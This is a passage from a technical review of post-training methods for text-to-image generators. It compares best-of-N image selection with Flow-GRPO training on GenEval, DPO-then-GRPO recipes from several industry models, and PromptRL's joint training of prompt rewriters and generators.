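Zhang and Liu also estimated how much of the gain selection would recover. They credited each prompt with the original generator's pass@k or the tuned generator's success rate, whichever was lower:

| Images to choose from | Spatial relations | Five other skills | All prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12% | 46% | 34% |
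| 4 | 26% | 76% | 59% |
| 8 | 41% | 90% | 73% |
| 32 | 63% | 97% | 85% |

Relations account for 35% of Flow-GRPO's total gain. For the other 65%, choosing among eight images does nearly as well as training. These percentages assume perfect selection, since the same detector chooses the images and checks whether they are correct.

### What changed on spatial relations

The original generator failed all 32 attempts on 31 of the 100 relation prompts. After tuning, 93% of the images for those prompts were correct, about the same as for relation prompts it had sometimes solved. On the other skills, success after tuning depended much more on success before it. Prompts the original generator had never solved averaged 31% correct images after tuning, compared with 93% for prompts it had solved 9 to 16 times.

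Many of the failures were in layout. For "a dog right of a tie", the original generator usually drew a dog wearing a tie. The detector found both objects in 30 of the 32 images but never in the requested arrangement. In a larger sample of 128 images per prompt, covering all 31 prompts, the original generator drew both objects in 28% of the images and arranged them correctly in 5% of those. The tuned generator arranged them correctly in 98% of the images where it drew both.

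A prompt can count as unlocked even if the original generator sometimes solved it. With 128 images per prompt, it solved 20 of the 31 prompts at least once, but none more than seven times. Selection could work for such prompts in principle, but would often need dozens or hundreds of images to find a correct one.

### Why one training run had both effects

According to Zhang and Liu, Flow-GRPO favours the better images in each group of 24 made from the same prompt, so noise that used to lead to a failure starts to produce an image like one of the successes. The effect is much like building best-of-24 selection into the weights. The amount of noise in the sampler is fixed, so the generator can't learn to search more widely when every image fails.

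If each image has success probability $p$, a group of 24 contains no success with probability $(1-p)^{24}$, which is under 2% when $p = 0.16$ but 62% when $p = 0.02$. Groups without a success can still provide a training signal because the reward gives partial credit. Two correct objects in the wrong arrangement earn 0.75, so the model can learn from these groups to draw both objects, but not where to place them.

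Second, all prompts share the same weights, so if the generator tends to ignore words like "left of", an update that helps on a prompt with some successes may also help on one with none. Zhang and Liu expect unlocking when many prompts fail for the same reason, the generator succeeds on some of them, and training includes enough such prompts. Relations meet all three conditions. When the original generator draws both objects, it arranges them correctly 39% of the time, and relation prompts made up 41% of the training samples.

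*How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026), another study of the same tuned generator, also suggests that training did more than reweight images. With a pass-or-fail reward, the ideal KL-regularised solution multiplies the odds of success by the same factor for every prompt, and reweighting the starting noise could in theory reach the same solution. The study found an average factor of about six, which would raise a 2% success rate only to about 11%. The actual gains varied between prompts far more than chance would explain, and they were larger where the original generator was weak. This is evidence against uniform reweighting, but it doesn't show that shared weights caused the difference.

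### Tests with held-out objects and without the KL penalty

To see which effect comes first, Zhang and Liu trained their own adapters on prompts that used 60 of GenEval's 80 kinds of object. The first run covered all the skills. After 14,000 images, the better of two images from the original generator matched a single image from the tuned one on every skill, and the tuned generator still almost always failed on prompts that the original had never solved.

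The second run used only relation prompts. The table shows the success rate on prompts whose two objects both appeared in training ("practised") or both did not ("held out"). The last two columns cover only the prompts that the original generator failed in all 32 attempts:

| Training images | All, practised | All, held out | Never solved, practised | Never solved, held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
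| 0 | 17% | 17% | 0% | 0% |
| 26,000 | 24% | 25% | 3% | 4% |
| 44,000 | 30% | 25% | 14% | 6% |
| 78,000 | 53% | 40% | 45% | 14% |
| 95,000 | 54% | 42% | 41% | 13% |

The early gains were small and similar for both kinds of object, as expected from sharpening. Unlocking came later and mainly helped with practised objects. At 78,000 images, practised-object prompts that hadn't appeared in training did as well as those that had. This supports the idea that learning passes between prompts through shared weights, but the generator doesn't seem to have learned a general rule for "left of" that works immediately with any object.

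Each of these runs used one GPU and one training seed, and the last two columns are based on only 13 and 17 prompts. Zhang and Liu also don't know why progress stopped after 78,000 images. Still, the early results suggest that a short training run may achieve little more than generating one extra image per prompt would.

The other test used a public Flow-GRPO version trained without the KL penalty. Zhang and Liu predicted that the penalty would preserve how the original generator rendered unusual phrases. With the penalty, "a purple bear" always produced a purple toy, which the detector classed as a teddy bear and marked wrong. Without it, the generator drew an animal and passed all 32 times. A toy bear arguably fits the prompt, so this gain partly reflects the detector's categories.

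Without the penalty, every image also took on the same pale background, and success rates on ten prompts fell more than 10 percentage points below the original generator's, compared with one prompt when the penalty was on. For "a white sandwich", the success rate was 28% originally, 84% after training with the penalty and 3% after training without it. Training unlocked relations both with and without the penalty.

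### Selection as people judge it

Zhang and Liu's study is a preprint on one base model and one training algorithm. On GenEval, its only judge is the detector that supplied the training reward. Bhatnagar's preprint uses the same generator and tuned version but adds human judgments on 398 new prompts. In the main comparison, a vision-language model with 8 billion parameters chose the best of 16 original images by answering one yes-or-no question about each. The table shows how many percentage points more often people found the chosen image correct than one tuned image:

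| Who chose the original image | Prompts without a position | Prompts with a position |
|---|---|---|
| 8-billion-parameter model, 16 images, first check | +2.2 | −36.7 |
| The same model, 16 new images, second check | +1.6 | −39.2 |
| 38-billion-parameter model, 16 images | +5.6 | −34.2 |
| A person, up to 8 images | +10.0 | −40.5 |

Human judges therefore also found a difference between prompts about relations and all other prompts. Over all prompts, the images chosen by the smaller model were 5.5 points behind a single image from the tuned generator in the first check and 6.5 points behind in the second. When people looked for a correct image themselves, about three images from the original generator were enough on prompts that didn't specify a position. This comparison may favour the original generator, because one person judged its images for a prompt one after another.

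People needed fewer images than Zhang and Liu's 4 to 10, and bias in the detector may be part of the reason. Bhatnagar used a similar judge, which recognised 90% of the correct tuned images but only 79% of the correct selected ones. The gap was even larger for the GenEval reward itself. A detector with this bias makes the original generator look worse relative to the tuned one, so Zhang and Liu's figures may overstate how many images selection needs.

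Selection beat training on some prompts. When a prompt asked for two counted groups, such as "three books and four bottles", people judged the selected image correct 37% of the time and the tuned model's image correct 18% of the time. Flow-GRPO's training prompts never asked for counts of more than one kind of object, which may explain the difference.

FLUX.1-dev showed much the same pattern. Two automatic judges, but no people, assessed the images, and both judges had to accept an image for it to count. Best-of-16 selection was 29 points behind a tuned version on position prompts and only 3 points behind on the rest.

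### When to leave the weights alone

**The generator sometimes succeeds already.** A developer can check this by taking a sample of real prompts and generating about 30 images for each. A 90% chance of at least one success requires about 8 images if 25% of them are correct, 45 if 5% are, and 229 if 1% are. Averages over prompts can hide the hard ones, so the developer should count successes separately for each prompt and skill.

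Training isn't necessarily the better choice for harder prompts. Wang and Ying (2026), in *Do Visual RL Gains Scale at Test Time?*, tested the same GenEval-tuned generator on GenEval2, whose prompts are more complex. A single image from the tuned generator scored 0.235 on average, while the best of four images from the original generator scored 0.337. The original also scored higher when the best of 128 images was chosen from each generator. The images were chosen using the benchmark's own score, so choosing them with a judge available in practice would probably give lower scores.

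**A reliable judge is available when the images are made.** In Bhatnagar's test, choosing among 16 images with different judges gave very different results. Except for the perfect judge, which knew the verdicts in advance, none of these judges took part in scoring:

| What the user receives | Correct, by two automatic judges |
|---|---|
| One original image | 41.2% |
| Best of 16 by PickScore | 46.5% |
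| Best of 16 by CLIP | 47.2% |
| Best of 16 by the 8-billion-parameter model | 58.8% |
| Best of 16 by a perfect judge | 75.6% |
| One tuned image | 68.0% |

Selecting from the 16 images with PickScore recovered only a fifth of the tuned generator's advantage, although the 16 often included a correct image. A score for general appeal is evidently a poor choice for getting objects and colours right.

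A judge's errors also matter more when correct images are rare. Suppose a judge accepts 95% of correct images and 20% of wrong ones. If 80% of the generated images are correct, 95% of the accepted ones will be correct. If only 20% are correct, 54% of the accepted ones will be, and generating more images won't raise that percentage.

Generating several images and keeping the best one can be enough when a task has a good automatic scorer. For text in images, the program that scored Flow-GRPO's training images can also pick the best output. Picking the best of about six images from the original model matched one image from the text-trained version, though only an automatic scorer checked the result. Zhang and Liu found that 12 images were needed when the text had to be exactly right. Training also enabled the generator to write 37 of the 42 phrases it had never written correctly before, so selection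 is less suitable for long or difficult text.

Many commercial generators are available only through an online service, so customers can't change the weights with a method such as Flow-GRPO. They can still rewrite the prompt, or request several images and choose one. Selection is also convenient when requirements change often, because changing the judge takes much less work than retraining the generator.

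A user who wants several different images has another reason not to change the model's weights. Zhang and Liu found that the average visual difference between images generated from the same prompt fell by a third after Flow-GRPO training, even with the KL penalty, although Liu and colleagues write that the method causes very little loss of variety. Zhang and Liu saw nearly as large a fall when they compared only correct images, so the removal of varied mistakes doesn't fully explain it.

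**The volume is low.** A developer who needs few images may never recover the cost of training.

### When training pays for itself

Keeping the best of eight images means generating seven more than the user receives. If a training run costs as much as 700,000 generations, it pays for itself after

$$\frac{700{,}000}{8-1} = 100{,}000$$

delivered images. These numbers are only illustrative. Below 100,000 images selection is cheaper, and above that training is, provided that the two give equally good results and the judge costs little to run.

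In Bhatnagar's timings, one image took 1.75 seconds on an A100 GPU, so 700,000 generations would take about 340 GPU-hours. The owner of the Flow-GRPO code puts its GenEval training at about 2,000 GPU-hours on similar hardware. Training would therefore save compute overall after about 267,000 delivered images compared with best-of-16, or about 573,000 compared with best-of-8. A newer training method that needs 90 hours on a faster GPU would lower the best-of-16 figure to about 36,000, even if each of those hours counts as three on the older GPU.

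Selection can also require fewer images than these figures imply. With a reliable pass-or-fail judge, the system can make up to eight images one at a time and stop at the first success. If half the images are correct, it will make two on average instead of eight, and the break-even point in the first example rises from 100,000 to about 700,000. If only 5% are correct, it will make nearly seven on average. The user may have to wait longer because the images are no longer made in parallel.

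A trained noise correction such as LeNO has its own break-even point. A break-even point means little for spatial relations, because 128 images from the original model still didn't match one image from the tuned model.

### Better prompts for spatial relations

Trying more starting noise doesn't help much if the generator usually gets the prompt wrong. Bhatnagar tried a search that concentrated on starting noise close to the best found so far, with the same limit of 16 images. By the automatic judges' scores, this raised success on position prompts from 40% to 48%, while a single image from the tuned generator succeeded 78% of the time.

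Another of Bhatnagar's experiments suggests that training mainly improves layout. On 33 prompts where training had helped a lot, having the tuned generator run the first 8 of 40 steps and the original generator finish the image kept 89% of the improvement. When the original generator went first and the tuned one finished, only 30% remained.

Rewriting the prompt can change the layout without training the generator, as RePrompt's and POET's gains on position showed. For the dog and the tie, a rewriter could describe the tie as lying on a chair to the dog's left, so an image of the dog wearing it would no longer match the prompt.

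Rewriting the prompt first gives selection more successes to choose from. If a rewritten prompt succeeded 57% of the time, as POET's did on average with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, three images would include a correct one 92% of the time. The average over many prompts would be lower, because some rewrites would still fail almost every time. Zhang and Liu didn't test rewritten prompts, so it isn't clear how many of the 31 prompts that failed every time rewriting would help. For someone who can't train the generator, rewriting a relation prompt still seems a better first step than generating more images.

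## Preference pairs first, reinforcement learning second

Developers who change the weights can use preference pairs first and then reinforcement learning. In the second half of 2025, the teams behind four large image generators published recipes that start with DPO and continue with GRPO or a similar method. The DPO stage is usually the larger one, because developers can prepare the pairs in advance and reuse them. The GRPO stage then makes fine corrections.

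### Qwen-Image

Alibaba's Qwen Team followed this order with Qwen-Image, a flow model with 20 billion parameters (*Qwen-Image Technical Report*, 2025). The team first fine-tuned the model on clear, detailed, realistic images, then ran DPO at large scale and finally GRPO at small scale.

For each prompt, the generator produced several images from different starting noises, and annotators picked the best and the worst to form a DPO pair. They could also mark the whole set as unsatisfactory. Some prompts came with a reference image showing a good result. If the generated images were far from it, annotators marked the worst one as rejected, and the reference image could serve as the preferred image.

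Reference images help with prompts the generator always gets wrong, because none of its own images would make a good winner. They may also bring back reference mismatch. The DPO loss uses the same weight at every noise level, like the version of Flow-DPO that preserved prompt match in the VideoAlign experiments.

The GRPO stage follows Flow-GRPO, including its random sampler and KL penalty. The team doesn't describe the reward model, so it isn't clear which faults this stage was meant to correct.

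After DPO and then GRPO, Qwen-Image's GenEval score rose from 0.87 to 0.91. The largest gain was in position, from 0.76 to 0.87, and counting rose from 0.89 to 0.93. The team gives no score between the two stages, so either could account for most of the overall gain. That gain is also small enough for GenEval's errors to matter. Jiao and colleagues' prompt rewriter produced a larger gain without changing the generator's weights, but it used GenEval's own evaluation models.

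### LongCat-Image

Meituan's LongCat Team used the same sequence for its 6-billion-parameter generator (*LongCat-Image Technical Report*, 2025). The prompts came from real users' requests in public datasets. The generator made six images for each prompt, and annotators scored them from 1 to 5. The team discarded images that scored 3, then paired those scoring 4 or 5 with those scoring 1 or 2. The images in each pair therefore differ by at least two points, which should leave fewer doubtful labels.

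The drawback of this rule is that a prompt produces no pair unless its six images include both a good one and a bad one. If only 5% of the images for a prompt are good, there is a 26% chance that the six include at least one good image.

DPO was meant to correct structural faults. For the later reinforcement learning stage, the team built four reward models, which score distortion, human preference, text accuracy, and whether an image looks AI-generated. The last one should push the generator towards images that look like real photographs, but it could also teach the generator to get better scores without making its images look more real to people.

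In a human evaluation on 400 prompts, LongCat-Image scored higher than Qwen-Image for realism and slightly lower for aesthetics. The team had also removed AI-generated images from most of its training data, so the realism can't be credited to the detector alone.

The published settings list 4,000 training steps for DPO and 300 for GRPO, but a GRPO step can take much more computation. DPO processed 256,000 pairs at 64 per step. Each pair took four network evaluations, for a total of about 1 million. GRPO's batch size is 32. If that means 32 images, each with 12 sampling steps and 12 training evaluations, GRPO took about 230,000 evaluations. If it means 32 prompts with 12 images each, as in DanceGRPO's standard settings, the total is about 2.8 million.

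### MPO: learning from one image at a time

GRPO has to wait for a whole group of images before it can update the generator. The LongCat Team developed monolithic policy optimization (MPO) to avoid this wait. MPO makes one image for a prompt, scores it and updates the generator immediately.

A single image has no group average to compare with, so MPO keeps a running estimate $\mu_c$ of the reward for each prompt, along with its uncertainty $\sigma_c$. When a new image earns reward $r$, the estimate changes as follows:

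$$\mu_c \leftarrow \mu_c + K(r-\mu_c), \qquad K = \frac{\sigma_c^2}{\sigma_c^2+\sigma_{\mathrm{obs}}^2},$$

where $\sigma_{\mathrm{obs}}$ is the assumed noise in a single reward. Suppose the estimate is 0.6, both uncertainties are 0.2, and the new image scores 0.8. Then $K$ is 0.5 and the estimate rises to 0.7. Measured against the old estimate, the image's advantage is 0.2. Old scores become less informative as the generator changes, so MPO increases the uncertainty in proportion to the KL divergence between successive versions of the generator.

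MPO then standardises the advantage using running averages over all prompts, and minimises

$$w_c\,\tilde A\,\|v_\theta - u\|^2.$$

Here $\tilde A$ is the standardised advantage, and $u$ is the target velocity that ordinary flow training would use for this image. The weight $w_c$ is larger for surprising rewards, and would be 1.5 in the example. The generator learns to reproduce good images, which have a positive advantage, and to predict the velocity less accurately for bad ones.

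Standardising over all prompts should stop MPO from exaggerating near-ties as GRPO does, because a difference of 0.001 stays small if rewards usually vary by 0.1. But MPO needs a good estimate for each prompt, and it can get one only by returning to that prompt several times. Its sampling rule favours uncertain and rarely used prompts, so many estimates may rest on very few images. The loss also has no lower limit when the advantage is negative, because the error can keep growing. A large enough increase in the error could damage the images, much as pushing away from losing images can in DPO.

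The team writes that MPO is more efficient and stable than GRPO. Both methods started from the same DPO-tuned generator, which is the right way to compare them, but the report contains no scores or training curves from the comparison.

### Z-Image and HunyuanImage 3.0

*Z-Image* (2025) describes another Alibaba generator, with about 6 billion parameters. Its developers limited DPO to faults that a program can check, such as misspelled text and wrong numbers of objects. A vision-language model made the candidate pairs, and people checked them. Training began with easy prompts, such as requests for a single word, and moved on to complex layouts.

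The developers then used GRPO to improve realism, aesthetics and instruction following. They trained the instruction score on labels from annotators, who clicked on each part of the prompt that an image had missed. An image that missed two of eight parts would score 0.75. The developers write that combining several rewards worked much better than using one, but give no figures.

Z-Image's division of work between DPO and GRPO is surprising, because on Janus-Pro GRPO improved counting while DPO made it worse. Z-Image's developers use DPO here mainly because a correct or misspelled word is easy to label automatically. Running GRPO after DPO may also help repair the kind of damage that Han and colleagues saw after Flow-DPO on text-rendering pairs.

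Z-Image's fast version, Z-Image-Turbo, doesn't strictly put DPO first. Its developers had already used reinforcement learning while distilling the generator to eight sampling steps.

Tencent's sequence is the longest. The *HunyuanImage 3.0 Technical Report* (2025) describes an 80-billion-parameter generator that went through two rounds of DPO, the first on a large set of pairs and the second on a smaller, curated one. Next came MixGRPO, which makes some sampling steps random and keeps the others deterministic, and then SRPO, which adds noise to an image, removes it in one step and backpropagates the reward's gradient. The last method, ReDA, moved the generator's outputs towards a distribution of high-reward images.

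| Generator | Source of the DPO pairs | Purpose of DPO | Later methods and their purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image | People choose the best and worst; some reference images | General preference | GRPO, for fine corrections |
| HunyuanImage 3.0 | A large set, then a curated one | Distortions, artefacts, unstable sampling | MixGRPO, SRPO and ReDA, for prompt match, realism and aesthetics |
| Z-Image | A vision-language model, checked by people | Text and counting | GRPO, for realism, aesthetics and instructions |
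| LongCat-Image | People score six images per prompt | Structural faults | GRPO or MPO, for realism, text and preference |

### No published test of either stage

All four teams got the sequence to work on a large generator. To show that both stages are useful, a team would have to remove one and give the other the same total computation. No team includes this ablation in its account of training and main results. The LongCat Team writes that DPO greatly reduced the share of bad images, but gives no percentage. The Z-Image developers show images from before and after the two stages combined.

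Tests of the finished generators can't fill this gap. Human evaluators preferred HunyuanImage 3.0 to HunyuanImage 2.1 by a margin of 14.1% on 1,000 prompts, but that result reflects the whole system, including pre-training. In the LongCat Team's benchmark table, HunyuanImage 3.0 scores 0.72 on GenEval, lower than Qwen-Image scored before any DPO or GRPO. Tencent's developers weren't aiming at GenEval, whose prompts they consider too short and formulaic, so the low score doesn't show that their extra stages failed.

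The four recipes aren't independent evidence for the order either, because the LongCat Team explains the order in almost the same words as the Qwen Team. For its separate image-editing model, the LongCat Team stopped after DPO and didn't use GRPO.

Developers' practice in 2026 is less clear. *Visual Generation in the New Era* links Wan-Image to two newer methods, DenseGRPO and ReFMA, and FireRed-Image-Edit and JoyAI-Image to DiffusionNFT. It doesn't give the order of training stages, so these examples don't show whether the developers kept DPO. The survey counts at least seven GRPO variants within a year, though that count includes MPO, which has no groups, and SRPO, which uses the reward's gradient. Developers evidently haven't settled on a method for the second stage.

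Research on language models offers a better design. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) compares supervised fine-tuning alone with supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO, by GRPO, or by both in either order. An image version would also have to equalise computation. For example, researchers could give each run 200 GPU-hours, using all 200 for DPO, all 200 for GRPO, or 100 for each in either order. If the two-stage runs did no better than the best single method, there would be little reason to use two stages.

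### Does DPO prepare the generator or restrict it?

The main technical argument for starting with DPO is that it can give GRPO more groups that contain a correct image to reinforce. At a 2% success rate, most groups of 24 images contain no correct image. If DPO first raises the rate to 10%, 92% of groups contain at least one.

*What Broke & Why* (2026) argues similarly that reinforcement learning for language-model agents has nothing to grade until the agent produces valid attempts. For these agents, however, supervised fine-tuning supplies those attempts, and DPO then teaches taste and safety before reinforcement learning optimizes heavily for the task. Image generators have usually had supervised fine-tuning too, so they need DPO before reinforcement learning mainly for skills they still lack.

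DPO also needs good examples to learn from, but developers can search for them once and reuse them, or supply reference images as the Qwen Team did. Starting with DPO isn't always necessary, since Liu and colleagues greatly improved Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium using GRPO without a DPO stage of their own.

Putting reinforcement learning last and keeping it short also gives the generator less time to exploit the reward model's errors. The reverse order has an advantage too, because DPO could then use pairs from the GRPO-tuned generator, and people could reject any strange images that the reward model had encouraged. The pairs would have to be new, since pairs made before GRPO can't show those faults.

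The strongest objection to starting with DPO is that it may reduce the variety that GRPO needs. Suppose 20% of the images generated for a prompt use an unusual layout that the second stage's reward model would score highly. A group of 12 images will then include at least one with that layout 93% of the time. If DPO cuts the layout's share to 1%, only 11% of groups will include one, and GRPO will have few chances to reinforce it.

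The LongCat Team saw a related problem when it built its editing model. It started from a version of the generator from before supervised fine-tuning and preference training, because it considered the later versions too narrow to learn varied editing tasks well. This is only indirect evidence about DPO, since supervised fine-tuning also narrows a generator, and the Z-Image developers used it deliberately for that purpose.

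A developer can check for this problem before running GRPO by measuring pass@k before and after DPO. If pass@1 and pass@32 both rise, DPO has made successes more common and has probably prepared the generator for GRPO. If pass@1 rises but pass@32 falls, the generator has become less likely to solve some prompts that it used to solve occasionally, and GRPO might do better starting from the version before DPO.

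## Using input-side methods on fine-tuned generators

Prompt rewriting and reinforcement learning both raise GenEval scores when used alone. A developer might expect to get both gains by rewriting prompts for a generator already tuned with reinforcement learning. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PromptRL*, found that rewriting made two such generators worse. They used Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model with no training in this task, to rephrase the test prompts:

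| Generator | GenEval, original prompts | GenEval, rewritten | Text rendering, original prompts | Text rendering, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3, untuned | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| DiffusionNFT | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

Flow-GRPO scored 0.81 on GenEval with rewritten prompts, below the 0.97 it would have reached if the gains from tuning and rewriting added up. Its lead over the untuned generator was 0.34 on the original prompts and 0.18 on the rewritten ones, so only about half the benefit of tuning remained after rewriting. These figures are approximate because Flow-GRPO's public version started from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, while the study labels its untuned generator simply "SD3".

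### Wording or meaning

Wang and colleagues conclude that the tuned generators had overfitted the wording of their training prompts. Flow-GRPO was trained on short prompts structured like GenEval's. Its training rewarded correct images for prompts such as "a photo of a green bench and a red car", but did not require it to do as well with longer descriptions of the same scenes.

The results in the table could also be explained by some rewrites losing a detail. If 12% of them did, a generator that succeeds 92% of the time would fall to 81% even if wording made no difference to it. The untuned generator would lose only 7 points, and clearer wording on the other prompts could more than make up for that. An untrained rewriter did lower FLUX.1-dev's counting score in the RePrompt experiments. Wang and colleagues describe their paraphrases as preserving the meaning, but they don't report checking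 this.

### How PromptRL trains the rewriter and generator together

PromptRL exposes the generator to varied wording during reinforcement learning and trains the rewriter at the same time. The generator is FLUX.1-dev and the rewriter is the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL.

For each training prompt $y$, the system makes a group of eight images. Two use the original prompt, and the other six each use a different rewrite. Every image also starts from its own noise. GRPO computes the advantages $A_i$ over all eight. With images 1 and 2 made from the original prompt and $y_i$ for the text behind image $x_i$, the two updates follow

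$$\nabla_\phi J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=3}^{8} A_i\,\nabla_\phi\log\pi_\phi(y_i\mid y)\Big], \qquad \nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{8} A_i\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x_i\mid y_i)\Big].$$

The rewriter trains on its six texts, and the generator trains on all eight images. The models share rewards, but no gradient passes between them, so developers can replace either model's training algorithm separately.

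Suppose one of the two images from the original prompt shows a red car, as do four of the six from rewrites. With a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the successes get an advantage of 0.77 and the failures −1.29. The rewriter becomes more likely to produce the four successful texts and less likely to produce the other two. The generator learns from the same six images, and also from one success and one failure with the user's own words. (A rewrite earns a further point for following the required output format, which the example ignores.)

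The rewrites should also help GRPO by making the images in a group more varied, so fewer groups have tied rewards. In a few examples, Wang and colleagues used CLIP to measure how similar the images for one prompt were. The similarity was 0.58–0.72 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 0.92–0.93 for FLUX.1-dev, which follows prompts more closely. Rewriting lowered FLUX.1-dev's similarity to 0.84–0.85.

### Keeping some original prompts

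An ablation varied how many of the eight images used the original prompt. The test then used original prompts only:

| Images from the original prompt | GenEval | Position | Two objects in two colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.83 | 0.51 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 0.77 | 0.37 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.81 |

These results are better evidence of sensitivity to wording than the first table, because the test prompts are the same in every row and a rewriter can't have removed anything from them. A generator that never trained on the original wording scored 0.11 lower than one that trained on it for a quarter of its images, and most of the difference came from position.

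The same row also shows that much of what the model learned carries over to new wording. Untuned FLUX.1-dev scores 0.66, so training on rewrites alone recovered 0.17 of the 0.28 gain on prompts in the original style.

Keeping one original prompt was worse than keeping none, which is harder to explain. Wang and colleagues suggest that the rewriter soon finds better wording, so the image from the original prompt almost always gets a negative advantage. But a correct image from the original prompt should still score above the group average whenever another image fails, and the generator can learn from that. The study gives one figure per setting, so the drop from 0.83 to 0.77 may partly be chance, though the large gap between keeping one and two original prompts is less likely to be.

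### How much joint training adds

PromptRL scored 0.97 on GenEval with rewriting and 0.94 without it. The main results list these scores beside Flow-GRPO's 0.92 and DiffusionNFT's 0.88, but that comparison is weak evidence about the training method because PromptRL started from FLUX.1-dev and Flow-GRPO from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Scores also depend on test settings; Liu and colleagues measured 0.95 for Flow-GRPO.

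The training curves provide a more controlled comparison because both runs updated the generator with Flow-GRPO's method, and only PromptRL also trained a rewriter. On GenEval, PromptRL needed roughly half as many images to reach the score where ordinary Flow-GRPO levelled off. On text rendering, it learned faster and reached a higher final score.

Wang and colleagues then gave generator-only training twice as many images as PromptRL:

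| Training | GenEval | Text rendering | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator only, twice the images | 0.93 | 0.93 | 23.85 |
| PromptRL, tested without rewriting | 0.94 | 0.97 | 24.01 |
| PromptRL, tested with rewriting | 0.97 | 0.98 | 24.05 |

PromptRL loses most of its lead on GenEval when the rewriter is not used. On the other two measures, the generator does nearly as well without the rewriter, so joint training seems to have improved the generator itself. All three columns report the same kind of score used to guide training. The comparison also counts images rather than computation, so it leaves out the extra computation PromptRL needs to run and train a second model. Its GenEval run used about 200,000 images on eight H100 GPUs.

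Wang and colleagues don't compare joint training with tuning the generator first and then training a rewriter for it. The sequential approach might avoid much of the loss in the opening table, where the rewriter had no training. On untuned Stable Diffusion 3, a rewriter trained for that generator raised the GenEval score from 0.58 to 0.83, while the untrained rewriter raised it only to 0.63. Swift-Image's developers trained their prompt enhancer against a fixed generator, but they didn't compare this with joint training either.

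PromptRL is still sensitive to wording. Replacing its rewriter with another language model, Qwen-3, lowered the GenEval score from 0.97 to 0.88, which is below the 0.94 the generator achieves with no rewriter. A developer who upgrades the rewriter therefore has to test the pair again and may have to retrain it. PromptRL's rewriter is easier to reuse than its generator. Without further training, it raised the score of SANA, another generator, from 0.62 to 0.70 and that of Stable Diffusion 3 from 0.58 to 0.77. Rewriters trained for those generators raised the scores to 0.76 and 0.83.

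### Rewriting instructions for image editing

Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern with FLUX.1-Kontext, a generator that edits an image according to a written instruction. EditReward, a reward model for such edits, gave these scores:

| System | Average | Changing attributes | Removing objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-Kontext | 1.19 | 1.15 | 0.55 |
| With untrained rewriting | 1.01 | 0.48 | 0.65 |
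| PromptRL, tested without rewriting | 1.36 | 1.35 | 0.98 |
| PromptRL, tested with rewriting | 1.43 | 1.39 | 1.24 |

The untrained rewriter did most of its damage on edits to an object's attributes, such as its colour. The generator was the released FLUX.1-Kontext, before any of PromptRL's reinforcement learning, so rewriting can do harm even when a generator hasn't overfitted to prompts during such training. Editing instructions may be easier to spoil than descriptions, because added detail can make the generator change something the user wanted to keep.

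Joint training of the rewriter and generator used 10,000 examples and about 60,000 generated edits. The rewriter could see the original image, so it could turn a vague instruction into one that named the object to remove. Even without the rewriter, the tuned generator kept about 70% of the improvement. But EditReward supplied both the training reward and the test score, so people using the system may see a smaller gain.

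### Earlier attempts to tune the text side and the image side

Two years before PromptRL, *Parrot* (Lee, Li and colleagues, 2024) trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 together with a prompt expander based on Google's PaLM 2 language model. The four rewards were prompt match, aesthetics, human preference and positive sentiment. Parrot compares images on each reward separately instead of adding the rewards with fixed weights. It discards an image if another in the batch scores at least as high on all four rewards and higher on at least one. Only the remaining images, about 20 to 30% of a batch of 256, are used to update the generator.

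Parrot also uses the user's prompt $y$ and the expanded prompt $y'$ together when it generates the final image:

$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_{\mathrm{null}} + w_1\,(\epsilon_y - \epsilon_{\mathrm{null}}) + w_2\,(\epsilon_{y'} - \epsilon_{\mathrm{null}}),$$

where $\epsilon_{\mathrm{null}}$ is the noise prediction for an empty prompt and both weights are 5. This is meant to stop added detail from crowding out the subject. For the prompt "A shiba inu", the expanded text alone produced a dog that took up only a small part of the picture.

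Lee and colleagues tested the versions on 1,632 prompts, with prompt match always measured against the user's own words:

| Version | Prompt match | Aesthetics | Human preference | Average of all four rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 0.232 | 0.576 | 0.193 | 0.325 |
| Generator tuned alone | 0.251 | 0.707 | 0.334 | 0.399 |
| Expander tuned alone | 0.166 | 0.649 | 0.262 | 0.347 |
| Both tuned separately | 0.166 | 0.631 | 0.257 | 0.340 |
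| Both tuned jointly | 0.167 | 0.740 | 0.341 | 0.390 |
| Joint version, expander removed | 0.236 | 0.603 | 0.201 | 0.335 |

Combining a generator and an expander that were tuned separately gave a lower average score than tuning either one alone. Training them jointly removed most of that drop, but the average was still slightly below that of the tuned generator without an expander. Compared with that generator, the joint version scored better on aesthetics, human preference and sentiment but much worse on prompt match, so the choice depends on how much prompt match matters. The average has little meaning because it mixes four different scales.

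Removing the prompt expander from Parrot's jointly tuned version took away most of its gains. Parrot's generator trained only on expanded prompts, much like PromptRL's version with no original prompts, and became even more dependent on expanded prompts than that version. In a user study with 100 prompts, raters preferred Parrot to four alternatives on all four qualities, but the study didn't include the generator tuned alone, which was Parrot's closest competitor on the automatic scores.

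In *TextCraftor*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) tuned the text encoder instead of a rewriter. They passed the gradients of an aesthetic predictor, HPS v2 and PickScore back through a 25-step generation into the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.5, while keeping the denoising network fixed. In an optional second stage, they froze the new encoder and tuned the denoising network with the same rewards. They report that using both stages improves the images further.

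This order avoids the mismatch in the opening table because the denoising network trains on the embeddings it will later receive. But the second stage also adds more training on the same rewards. A fair test would compare the combination with giving the same extra training to the encoder or the denoising network alone.

### Selecting images from a DPO-tuned generator

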